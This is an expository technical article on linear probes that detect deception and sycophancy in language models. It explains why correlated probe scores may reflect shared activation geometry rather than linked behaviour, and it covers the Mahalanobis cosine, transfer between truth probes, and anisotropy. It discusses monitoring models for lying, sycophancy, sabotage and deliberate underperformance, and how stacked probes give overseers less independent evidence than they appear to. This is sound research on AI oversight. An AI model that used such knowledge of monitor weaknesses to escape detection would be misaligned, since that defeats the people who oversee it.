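# Do correlations between probes on one representation reflect behaviour or shared geometry?

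## Probes, their scores, and four things called correlation

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates one property of a language model's processing, such as whether the model is deceiving its user, from the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers often fit several probes to the same numbers, and the probes' scores often rise and fall together. Sometimes this is because the behaviours themselves occur together, since a model that flatters may also lie. The geometry of the numbers can also make the scores correlate even when the behaviours are unrelated.

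A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers. For each token, the network keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, describe its value at any layer as the vector the token starts with plus everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks have added so far. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, a vector h that usually has several thousand entries.

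A linear probe turns that vector into one number:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

The weight vector w is the probe direction, b is an offset, and s is the probe score. A conversation has many tokens, so whoever uses the probe must also decide which to score. They could, for example, score only the last token of the reply, or average the scores of all the tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. Linear probes appeal to people today largely because they need little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a probe adds only one inner product per token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes matched the performance of medium-sized language-model monitors with about a millionth of the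 computation. Google DeepMind now uses probes to guard against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini.

### Three ways to fit a probe

Fitting a probe requires labelled examples, usually in contrasting pairs. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) built their deception set from 306 facts. A system prompt described the assistant as honest or deceptive, the user asked for a fact, and the reply stopped five words before its end, when it could still have been true or false. The probe read only the reply, which had the same words in both versions. For sycophancy, or deferring to a user's stated belief over the accurate answer, they used exchanges in which a professor asserts something and the assistant either repeats a false claim or states the truth.

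Let μ₁ be the mean activation of the examples that have the property and μ₀ the mean of those that lack it. The difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call a mass-mean probe, is simply

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

It ignores how widely the examples scatter around those means. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the scatter:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

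Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary around the mean of their class. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight on directions in which examples differ for reasons unrelated to the label. Σ_W has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions, so in practice one adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting.

Logistic regression has no closed formula. It searches for the w and b that minimise

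$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)$$

where y is +1 for examples with the property and −1 for the rest. *Telling FIBS* (2026) gives this loss for probes that detect sabotage and deception. Most users add a penalty on the length of w. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression and the discriminant share a direction in the limit of unlimited data. With few examples in many dimensions a plane can usually separate the classes perfectly, and then a lightly penalised logistic probe drifts towards the plane with the widest margin.

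These recipes can give very different directions. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and within each class the first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, with no correlation between them. The difference of means is (1, 1). The discriminant is (1/9, 1), which puts little weight on the noisy coordinate. The cosine between the two is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees, although both are probes for the same property from the same data. If the classes are Gaussian, the discriminant ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 77% of the time, and the difference of means does so 67% of the time. Written as a fraction, this percentage is the AUROC, the usual measure of a probe, for which 0.5 is chance. Real activations show the same gap. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, Sadeghi and Becker got an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98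 from a covariance-adjusted direction and 0.60 to 0.89 from the plain difference of means. A correlation between two difference-of-means probes is therefore not comparable to a correlation between two logistic probes, even when the labels and the model are the same.

### Two probes that correlate at 0.6

In a hypothetical example, a deception probe and a sycophancy probe are fitted separately to the same layer of the same model, and their scores on a set of conversations have a Pearson correlation of 0.6. Predicting either score from the other with a straight line would then account for 36% of its variance. In a similar real case, Bajwa and Poesio fitted both kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but at different layers, 12 for deception and 19 for sycophancy.

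Most readers would explain the correlation as behavioural coupling, a dependence between two things the model does. For example, when it flatters, it also lies. A related explanation is that the behaviours overlap by definition, since agreeing with a claim that the model represents as false is arguably already a lie. The correlation may also come from the choice of conversations. If half of them feature an insistent user with something to hide, both behaviours become more likely in that half, and the correlation is due to the prompts as much as to the model.

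Other explanations for the correlation don't involve misbehaviour. A few directions may account for most of the variation in the activations, and both probes may partly align with them. Some activation vectors are longer than others, which increases the magnitude of every probe's score. Both training sets may have contrasted an ordinary prompt with an unusual one, so that both probes learned to detect unusual prompts. Flattery and lying often appear together in human writing, so a model may represent them similarly regardless of how it behaves.

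The overlap between the definitions of deception and sycophancy does not guarantee that probes for the two will agree. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a set of sycophantic lies by asking Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a science question, asking again with a user biography and a preferred answer attached, and keeping the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on five kinds of true and false statement scored about 0.55 on these lies, barely above chance.

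The choice among explanations matters in practice because an operator who runs several probes may treat them as independent evidence and act when two of them fire. Suppose each probe wrongly flags 5% of innocent conversations. Two independent probes would both flag an innocent conversation 0.25% of the time, or once in 400. If their scores correlate at 0.6 among innocent conversations and follow a joint normal distribution, both fire about 1.6% of the time, or once in 64. McKenzie and colleagues average a probe's score with that of a separate language model, and they state that this makes sense only if the two carry complementary information. They had some evidence for this, since adding a monitor weaker than the probe still improved the result. Two probes on one activation are less likely to carry complementary information, because any peculiarity of that activation is in the input to both.

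The other consequence is that a correlation of 0.6 can lead people to make claims about the model's character, such as "This model's sycophancy is a form of dishonesty." Careful researchers also use probe results to explain behaviour. Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual truth transfer worse to sycophantic lying in chat models than in their base models (an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.74 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama), and suggested that the changed geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Their tentative wording seems right, since they measured what a probe can read.

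### Four quantities

"The deception and sycophancy directions are correlated" can mean at least four things, and each takes different data to establish.

| Quantity | What one computes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction cosine | The cosine of the angle between the two probe directions | The two weight vectors and nothing else |
| Score correlation | The Pearson correlation of the two probe scores | Activations for a stated set of inputs; no labels |
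| Correlation of behaviours | The correlation of two ratings of the model's outputs | The model's responses, each rated for both behaviours; no activations |
| Cross-effect of an intervention | The change in one behaviour after an edit along the other's probe direction | Access to the activations during a run, the new outputs, ratings of them, and a control direction |

The direction cosine, which measures the angle between two probes' weight vectors, is the easiest of the four to compute and to over-interpret. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes for six metacognitive properties in five models. No pair had an absolute cosine above 0.25, the mean was below 0.06 in every model, and the paper concludes that the six are structurally independent. Yet in the same data a single component accounted for 68 to 97% of the variance of the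 raw mean differences, which the paper attributes to a shared signal that someone had modified the prompt. Trained probes with a low cosine can still have strongly correlated scores. This can happen even when their weight vectors are perpendicular, if the activations spread mostly along a line between them. The cosine also depends on the coordinates used. Many pipelines rescale every coordinate to unit variance before fitting, and the angle between two weight vectors in the rescaled coordinates generally differs from the angle in the original ones, even though the probes' scores are the same.

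The 0.6 in the running case is a score correlation. It doesn't depend on the probes' offsets or the lengths of their weight vectors, but it can change with the set of conversations used to compute it. Its meaning also depends on what each probe detects, which may be unclear. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused. A probe for harmful requests scored it 0.998 and a probe for harmful responses scored it 0.069, and both were correct. Similarly, a sycophancy probe may respond to pressure from the user or to the model giving in, and a correlation with deception would mean something different in each case.

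Measuring the correlation between behaviours requires looking at what the model wrote. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They pushed three models towards each of 24 traits by prompting and by training, had a language-model judge rate the responses on every trait, and ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits. Sycophancy grouped with narcissism, risk affinity and power-seeking, while honesty-humility loaded on a separate factor with cooperation and rule-based ethics. This is only mild evidence against flattery and dishonesty being one disposition, because honesty-humility is a personality construct broader than not deceiving people, and each data point is a whole altered model. The 0.6 correlation was found across conversations, and two traits can be correlated across conversations even if they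 are unrelated across versions of a model.

Errors in rating behaviour can also distort the measured correlation. On sycophancy, Li and colleagues found that average agreement between three judge models was 0.44 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Noise of that size pulls the correlation towards zero, while a judge that gives generally unpleasant replies worse ratings on every trait pushes it up. Yes-or-no labels also limit how high the correlation can be. If the model deceives in 5% of conversations and is sycophantic in 40%, the correlation between the two labels cannot exceed 0.28, even if every deceptive reply is also sycophantic. In that case, a behavioural correlation of 0.25 and a score correlation of 0.6 would not show that the probes exaggerate the relationship, because 0.25 is close to the maximum possible for the labels.

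The fourth quantity is a causal effect. To measure it, one adds a multiple of the deception probe's direction to the activations during a run (steering), or removes the activations' component along that direction (ablation), and checks whether the replies become more or less sycophantic. Unlike a correlation, a causal effect can be asymmetric. Changing deception may alter sycophancy even if changing sycophancy does not alter deception. When Hunter and colleagues trained traits into models, the effect of trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of B on A, with a rank correlation of 0.18 under supervised fine-tuning. The test must also measure the behaviour itself, because Bajwa and Poesio often shifted a model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript was deceptive while its own replies hardly changed.

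### Decodable and used

The gap between the first two quantities and the last two reflects an older problem, which is that a property can be decodable without being used. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from the activations, and used if the model's output depends on it. Probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a "rich catalogue" of information present in activations. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) makes a similar distinction between probing, which can show how extractable a property is, and causal methods, which may show which properties the model relies on.

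Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can recover information that a network's task does not require. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one of the encoders with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for the same encoder trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a companion experiment with the same type of encoder, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% when training started from random word vectors instead. These networks were small by present standards and the probes had a hidden layer, so the numbers do not carry over to linear probes on a current model,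 but current models can plausibly also retain information from their inputs that they do not need.

The split also appears in large models. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (*Decodability is Not Causality*, 2026) found that in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, ablating features that only the probe relied on flipped 6% of the model's true-or-false answers, while ablating features that the answer was also sensitive to flipped up to 27%. The deception and sycophancy probes could each be accurate, and could correlate at 0.6, through features that only the probes rely on. The correlation would then reflect what the activations contain, even if the model lied and flattered on entirely separate occasions.

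## How probe weights and activation covariance fix the correlation

The correlation of 0.6 between the deception and sycophancy scores depends only on the probes' weight vectors and the covariance of the activations over the conversations chosen for scoring.

Let h_i be the activation for conversation i, and h̄ the average over all n conversations. The covariance matrix of the activations is

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top$$

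It has a row and a column for every coordinate of the activation, with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances between coordinates everywhere else. Probe a gives conversation i the score w_a·h_i + b_a, and its average score is w_a·h̄ + b_a. Subtracting the average removes the offset and leaves w_a·(h_i − h̄). Multiplying this by the same expression for probe b, and averaging over the conversations, gives the covariance of the two scores, w_a·Σw_b. The same steps with one probe give the variance of its scores, w_a·Σw_a. The score correlation is therefore

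$$r_{ab}=\frac{w_a\cdot\Sigma w_b}{\sqrt{(w_a\cdot\Sigma w_a)\,(w_b\cdot\Sigma w_b)}}$$

This identity holds for activations with any distribution and includes neither the labels nor the model's replies. It applies to raw scores, so converting them to probabilities first will change the correlation somewhat. If a score is an average over the tokens of a reply, then h_i is the average activation over those tokens. For probes at different layers, like Bajwa and Poesio's at layers 12 and 19, the matrix in the numerator must instead hold the covariances between the two layers' activations.

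### The Mahalanobis cosine

Every covariance matrix Σ has a square root, a symmetric matrix Q with QQ = Σ, so w_a·Σw_b equals the ordinary inner product of Qw_a and Qw_b. The score correlation is therefore the cosine of the angle between Qw_a and Qw_b. Along each principal direction, one of the perpendicular axes on which the activations are uncorrelated, Q multiplies the weight by the standard deviation of the activations. So a direction in which the activations barely vary contributes almost nothing to the correlation unless the weights on it are very large.

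This quantity is the Mahalanobis cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) traces the name to face-recognition software from 2003. The name can confuse people who know the Mahalanobis distance, which weights by the inverse of Σ rather than by Σ itself. They differ because the distance compares data points, while the cosine compares weight vectors, which scale inversely to the data. If a coordinate of the activations is divided by ten, a probe needs ten times the weight on it to give the same score.

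Two probes can have a direction cosine of zero and still produce strongly correlated scores. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). These weights are perpendicular, since 1 − 1 = 0. But the scores have covariance 9 − 1 = 8, and each has variance 9 + 1 = 10, so their correlation is 0.8. Both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate, to which the probes give the same weight. The probes give the second coordinate opposite weights, but it varies too little to reduce the correlation much.

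In the opposite case, the variances are 1 and 9 and the weights are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The inner product of the weights is 9 − 1 = 8 and each squared length is 10, so the direction cosine is 0.8. The covariance of the scores is 9×1 − 1×9 = 0, so the scores are uncorrelated. The table gives each pair of probes under both sets of variances.

| Probe weights | Direction cosine | Score correlation, variances 9 and 1 | Score correlation, variances 1 and 9 |
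|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |

The last two columns use the same probes on different inputs. If two weight vectors don't lie on the same line, their scores can have any correlation strictly between −1 and 1, depending on the covariance matrix. How uneven the variances must be depends on the correlation. If κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, the correlation between the scores of perpendicular probes has an absolute value of at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). With κ = 9 this bound is 0.8, which the first pair reaches. With κ = 1,000 it is 0.998.

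So neither number can stand in for the other, and even two probes with similar directions may disagree on a new set of inputs.

### Why trained probes often have small cosines

Fitting a probe can itself push the two numbers apart, because it can put large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, work this out for probes fitted by least squares to a numerical target, with a penalty λ on the squared length of the weight vector. On principal direction i, the weight is

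$$w_i=\frac{c_i}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda/n}$$

where c_i is the covariance between the target and the activations along that direction, and σ_i² is the variance of the activations along it. Without a penalty, the fit divides by a number close to zero wherever the activations are nearly constant. Chance alone gives an irrelevant direction a covariance of about σ_iσ_f/√n with the target, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. The weight is then about σ_f/(σ_i√n), which grows without limit as σ_i shrinks. Least squares on class labels gives the same direction as the linear discriminant, so the result covers that probe too, and a lightly penalised logistic probe plausibly behaves in a similar way.

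In a small transformer trained on a three-state random process, the activations had a variance of about 0.00000001 along the unpenalised probe's direction and 5.1 along a penalised probe's direction. The unpenalised probe still predicted its target better, with a mean squared error of 0.00009 against 0.004.

Suppose that two probes for the same property each have a weight of 1 on a shared direction with variance 1. Each also has random weights of about 0.1, unrelated to the other probe's, on 8,000 other directions, each with variance 0.0001. These random weights add 80 to the squared length of each weight vector but only 0.008 to the variance of its scores. The direction cosine is therefore around 0.01, but the score correlation is 0.99.

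In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and Konstas measured how much multiplying by the covariance changes the direction of real weight vectors. They trained 150 probes on activations from two models' written-out reasoning. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation into a run of the same question without the reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. They compared each w with Σw, whose entries are the covariances between each activation coordinate and the probe's score. The median cosine between w and Σw was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. Σw pointed in almost the same direction as the difference between the two class means, with a cosine of 0.99.

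Theory predicts this last figure, because for a linear discriminant Σw is an exact multiple of the difference between the class means. If probe b is a discriminant, the numerator of the correlation formula, w_a·Σw_b, is proportional to the difference between probe a's mean scores on the two classes of b's task. This links the score correlation to transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one task works on another.

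Comparisons between attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, need the same correction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads by the cosine between their weight matrices, after scaling each matrix by how much the activations vary along each principal axis. Without this scaling, the cosine would give directions in which the activations barely vary the same weight as directions in which they vary a lot.

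### Predicting transfer between kinds of truth

In February 2026, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to explain why some truth probes work on each other's data and others fail. Five of their ten datasets held true and false statements of different kinds: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A sixth held the sycophantic lies, and a seventh held statements made after a request to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. The other three were existing tests of insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lying. The probes were logistic regressions with a very light penalty, and they read activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, averaged over the tokens of the reply.

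For each ordered pair of datasets, a probe trained on the first was tested on the second, giving a transfer AUROC. Its direction was then compared with that of a probe trained on the second dataset, using both the direction cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine, with the activation covariance Σ taken from the test data. Most direction cosines were near zero, even for pairs that transferred almost perfectly, such as definitional to empirical truth (AUROC 0.99). A linear fit on the direction cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer AUROC, and one on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98%. The gap was smaller for ranking the pairs, where the squared rank correlations were 0.75 and 0.95 respectively.

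They attribute this to the activations varying in few directions. They put the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions that carry the variance, at fewer than 100 out of 8,192, though their appendix gives fewer than 200. Weights on the thousands of remaining directions affect the direction cosine but hardly affect the scores. Simulations with five artificial distributions supported this explanation, with R² of at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and at most 0.553 for the direction cosine.

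### The proof

In June, Ying and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation for this close fit. They also repeated the measurement on three models and 24 datasets, including gender classification and standard language benchmarks. R² was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.06 and 0.72 for the direction cosine. For the model and layer used in February, the direction cosine's R² was only 0.44 this time.

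The proof concerns a probe a, trained elsewhere, and a task b with equally many positive and negative examples. Let δ be the difference between the class means and Σ_W the within-class covariance. Each class mean lies half of δ from the overall mean, so the total covariance splits into two parts:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_W+\tfrac14\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Next, measure how well probe a separates the classes of task b by the gap between its mean scores for the two classes, in units of its standard deviation within a class:

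$$d=\frac{w_a\cdot\delta}{\sqrt{w_a\cdot\Sigma_W w_a}}$$

The score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one has mean w_a·δ and variance 2w_a·Σ_Ww_a, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero. If the scores within each class are Gaussian, which is a much weaker condition than Gaussian activations, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

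where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For probe b, take the linear discriminant of task b. No other direction separates the classes better, so its own value of d is the maximum; call it D, the Fisher distance. Substituting the split covariance into the correlation formula gives

$$r_{ab}=\frac{d}{D}\sqrt{\frac{1+D^2/4}{1+d^2/4}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{d}{\sqrt{4+d^2}}\quad\text{as }D\to\infty$$

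As d grows, the AUROC and the correlation both rise steeply at first and then level off. Because the two curves have similar shapes, plotting the AUROC against the correlation gives a nearly straight line, with a slope of 1/√π (about 0.56) in the middle. The line bends when the correlation gets close to 1, where the AUROC is already near its maximum.

Statisticians have long used the limiting formula to convert a standardised difference between two equal-sized groups into the correlation between the measurement and group membership. De Jonge, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2026) list it among the standard conversions in *Can we include dichotomous variables in meta-analytic structural equation modeling?* Here, the measurement is probe a's score and the groups are the labels of task b, so the formula gives the correlation between the two. For any D, this correlation exactly equals r_ab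 times the correlation between probe b's scores and the same labels. This holds because probe b is the best linear predictor of the labels, so the part of the labels it misses is uncorrelated with every other linear score.

This makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. The Fisher distances in the experiments all exceeded 20 and averaged 285 in the main condition, which would put the class means hundreds of standard deviations apart. Each training half had fewer examples than the activations had dimensions, so some direction will separate the training examples with almost no scatter, whatever the model represents. On those examples, probe b's scores nearly reproduce the labels, so correlating probe a with probe b is close to correlating probe a with the labels. Much of the agreement probably comes from measuring probe a's separation of the classes twice, once on each half of the data.

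The linear relation fails under conditions that are common in practice. If the reference probe is a difference of means instead of a discriminant, R² falls to 0.79 on the same data. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) studies such probes in a simple setting, where a probe learns to tell squares from circles on red examples and is then tested on blue ones. The gap between the probe's average scores for blue squares and blue circles grows with the ordinary cosine between the red and blue mean differences. The AUROC also depends on the scatter along the probe direction, which that cosine doesn't measure.

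Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance also makes the linear fit worse. The Mahalanobis cosine then equals exactly d/D, which doesn't level off the way the AUROC does, and R² drops to 0.83. When the classes overlap heavily, each task has its own slope. In synthetic data with D between 0.1 and 2, a single line through all the tasks gave an R² of 0.67.

Rare behaviours cause a different problem, because rarity shrinks the correlation without changing the AUROC. If a fraction π of the examples is positive, the ¼ in the split covariance becomes π(1 − π). In synthetic data with π as low as 0.004, R² fell to 0.84. Under De Jonge and colleagues' formula, a gap of half a standard deviation yields a correlation of 0.24 when the groups are equal in size and 0.07 when one makes up 2% of the total. A deception probe could therefore transfer well to sycophancy but correlate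 only weakly with a sycophancy probe on everyday traffic in which sycophancy is rare.

### One fact or two

A deception probe's scores may correlate with a sycophancy probe's, and the deception probe may also detect sycophancy. On a balanced set of labelled sycophancy examples, these findings are largely the same fact, so the second adds little evidence that the two properties are related. By the limiting formula, a correlation of 0.6 with a good sycophancy probe corresponds to d = 1.5 and an AUROC of 0.86 for the deception probe. An AUROC of 0.55, about what the truth probes scored on sycophantic lies, corresponds to a correlation of 0.09. Ying and colleagues note that earlier work on how often two classifiers agree on unfamiliar data used an algebraically identical cosine.

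The two findings can provide separate information if they come from different inputs. If the 0.6 correlation came from ordinary conversations and the AUROC from a dedicated sycophancy test, the AUROC shows that the probes still agree when the activation covariance changes. Transfer in the other direction, from the sycophancy probe to deception examples, involves another covariance matrix, so it can be better or worse even though the correlation formula is symmetric in the two probes.

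### Are truth directions orthogonal?

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argued from the cosines between probe directions that models have no common direction for truth. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, ranging from general knowledge to biology and arithmetic, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the answer was correct. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes for factual recall worked on one another's data, but most other pairs transferred badly. Most cosines were below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, and the cosine accounted for 35% of the variance in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new task. They also fitted probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the coordinates these probes used overlapped by less than 15%.

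"Near-orthogonal" is too strong a term for cosines that approach 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions seldom have a cosine above 0.05. The disjoint coordinates are even weaker evidence. If two coordinates of the activation correlate at 0.9, two probes that each read a different one have a direction cosine of zero and a score correlation of 0.9. A sparse fit may choose between two such coordinates almost arbitrarily. Covariances between coordinates matter a great deal in real models. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variance of each coordinate and dropped the covariances, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.44 on the truth datasets and from 0.94 to 0.002 on the language benchmarks.

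Activation covariance does not explain the failed transfers, however. Azizian and colleagues measured AUROC directly, and a low AUROC on a task goes with a low score correlation on that task. They also trained a probe on six tasks at a time and tested it on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially. Even the best weighted sum of the six other probes, fitted to the seventh task's own labels, did worse than that task's own probe. These results don't depend on cosine similarity, so the evidence for task-specific probes is stronger than the evidence for the title's claim of orthogonality, which rests mostly on cosines and so ignores how the activations vary.

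Ying and colleagues reply that poor transfer between pairs doesn't rule out a common direction, because a probe trained on all their domains together did well on every one. However, steering along a general direction slightly worsened the model's factual answers. Their logical point is fair, but the joint probe is only modest evidence for a common direction, because a sum of several unrelated probes would also do well on the tasks that went into it. Azizian and colleagues interpret their own joint probe this way, and it did only slightly worse than the specialised ones. Success on a kind of truth absent from the training data would be more convincing.

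Even the sign of the correlation between two probes can depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about which country a city is in. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0), while those from the middle layers ranked them correctly. On the negated statements, the early probes' scores would therefore have a strong negative correlation with those of a probe trained to rank these statements correctly. Poulis and colleagues attribute the reversal to the early probes mostly picking up a direction whose relation to truth flips when the sentence contains a "not". The negative correlation would therefore be a weak basis for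 concluding that the model's grasp of affirmative truth opposes its grasp of negated truth.

### What produced the covariance

Every correlation between probe scores is geometric, because it depends only on the probe weights and the activation covariance matrix. The model's behaviour can still be responsible for the correlation, because behaviour is one of the things that make activations differ between conversations. Asking whether the 0.6 reflects behaviour or geometry is therefore badly posed, and it is more useful to ask what produced the covariance on these inputs.

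Suppose the two scores are uncorrelated among honest conversations and also among deceptive ones, but deception raises both by two standard deviations. If half the conversations are deceptive, the overall correlation is 0.5. If 2% are, it is 0.07. The proportion matters less when the groups differ less. De Jonge and colleagues simulate a case in which two measurements correlate at 0.40 within each group and the groups differ by 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. The overall correlation is 0.45 with equal groups and 0.40 when one group makes up 2%. If the two groups were instead long and short conversations, or English and French ones, the arithmetic would be the same, but the 0.5 would have nothing to do with deception.

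## Anisotropy: common means and high-variance directions

Some of the covariance between the deception and sycophancy scores could come from how activations are spread, regardless of what the model is doing. In most language models the spread is very uneven. Researchers call this anisotropy, but they use the word for several things: a large vector common to all activations, a few directions along which activations vary much more than along the rest, and a few coordinates that take enormous values at certain tokens. The common vector has no effect on the correlation between scores, but a high-variance direction can produce a strong correlation. A few extreme tokens can too, if someone pools scores from every position in a text.

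### The common mean

The average activation over the inputs, m, adds the same constant, w·m, to every score of a probe with weights w. Like the probe's offset, this constant has no effect on the correlation between two probes' scores.

The cosine between two activations, however, depends heavily on m, because it measures angles from the origin. If all activations have length 1, the average cosine between two drawn at random is the squared length of m, so an average cosine of 0.75 means that m is 87% as long as an activation. The score correlation depends on how the variation around m is distributed over directions, which the average cosine does not determine.

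Much of the literature on anisotropy reports this average cosine or the length of the common vector. *All-but-the-Top* (Mu and Viswanath, 2017) studied older word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. The length of the common vector was between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) defined anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly sampled words and measured it in three networks whose word vectors depend on context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Recent models can be just as anisotropic. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) examined UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. In its middle layers, the cosine was about 0.75 between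 two random activations of the same kind and 0.65 between a text activation and an image activation.

Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. One explanation is that the training loss keeps pushing the vectors of rare words in the same direction. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their vocabulary. These models were also anisotropic in at least some layers, as were most of the transformers for speech and images. When the same vector was added to every input of an untrained transformer block, the block's attention concentrated on fewer tokens. In BERT's training checkpoints, the vectors that attention compares drifted along common or opposite directions as attention sharpened. Godey et al. suggest that training favours sharp attention,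 which produces the drift. This is plausible, but "inherent" is too strong, since one of their vision transformers (MiT) was close to isotropic. The dispute matters little for probes, because adding the same vector to every representation doesn't change the correlation between probe scores, whatever the vector's cause.

A common vector also doesn't necessarily stop a probe from working. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report an average cosine of 0.9999 between the internal states of Mamba-130M, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. A small neural probe on its final states put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, which they attribute to anisotropy. But a probe on Mamba's outputs, taken at regular intervals, worked moderately well, even though these outputs had a slightly higher average cosine than the final states on a separate set of sentences (0.9999 against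 0.9992). RoBERTa, a small transformer, had an average cosine of 0.98 on that separate set and gave the best probes. A probe's success depends on whether the small variation around the mean contains the property in a form the fitting procedure can find.

The model may still depend on the common mean vector. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, this vector was 33 to 44% as long as a typical activation. Most units in the feed-forward blocks were off by default because their weights opposed it. Removing the activations' component along the mean at layer 10 increased strong firing about ninefold. It also shifted the next-token predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.52, compared with 0.02 for an equally large change along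 a random direction.

However, a mean is common only to a particular set of inputs. The Phi-2 mean for prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98 with the mean for other prose, but only 0.76 to 0.84 with the mean for code. Scoring prose and code together therefore produces two clusters around different means, and the difference between the means becomes variance in the pooled data. The same happens with text and images in UniAR. An offset that is harmless within each source can thus become a high-variance direction when sources are mixed.

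### One high-variance direction

Suppose two probe directions have length 1, and each has a weight of 0.2 on the same direction u, along which the activations have variance 100. The rest of the two weight vectors is perpendicular, and the activations have variance 1 in every other direction. By the formula for the score correlation, the covariance is

$$0.2\times0.2\times100=4$$

Each score has variance 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 1 = 4.96, so the correlation is 4/4.96, or about 0.81, even though the cosine between the two probe directions is only 0.04. Removing the activations' component along u reduces both the covariance and the correlation to zero.

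Only 4% of each probe's squared length lies along u, yet u accounts for 81% of the variance of its scores. If one probe's weight on u is −0.2 instead of 0.2, the correlation becomes −0.81. u produces a strong correlation only when both probes have a substantial weight on it; with weights of 0.2 and 0.02, the correlation is 0.18.

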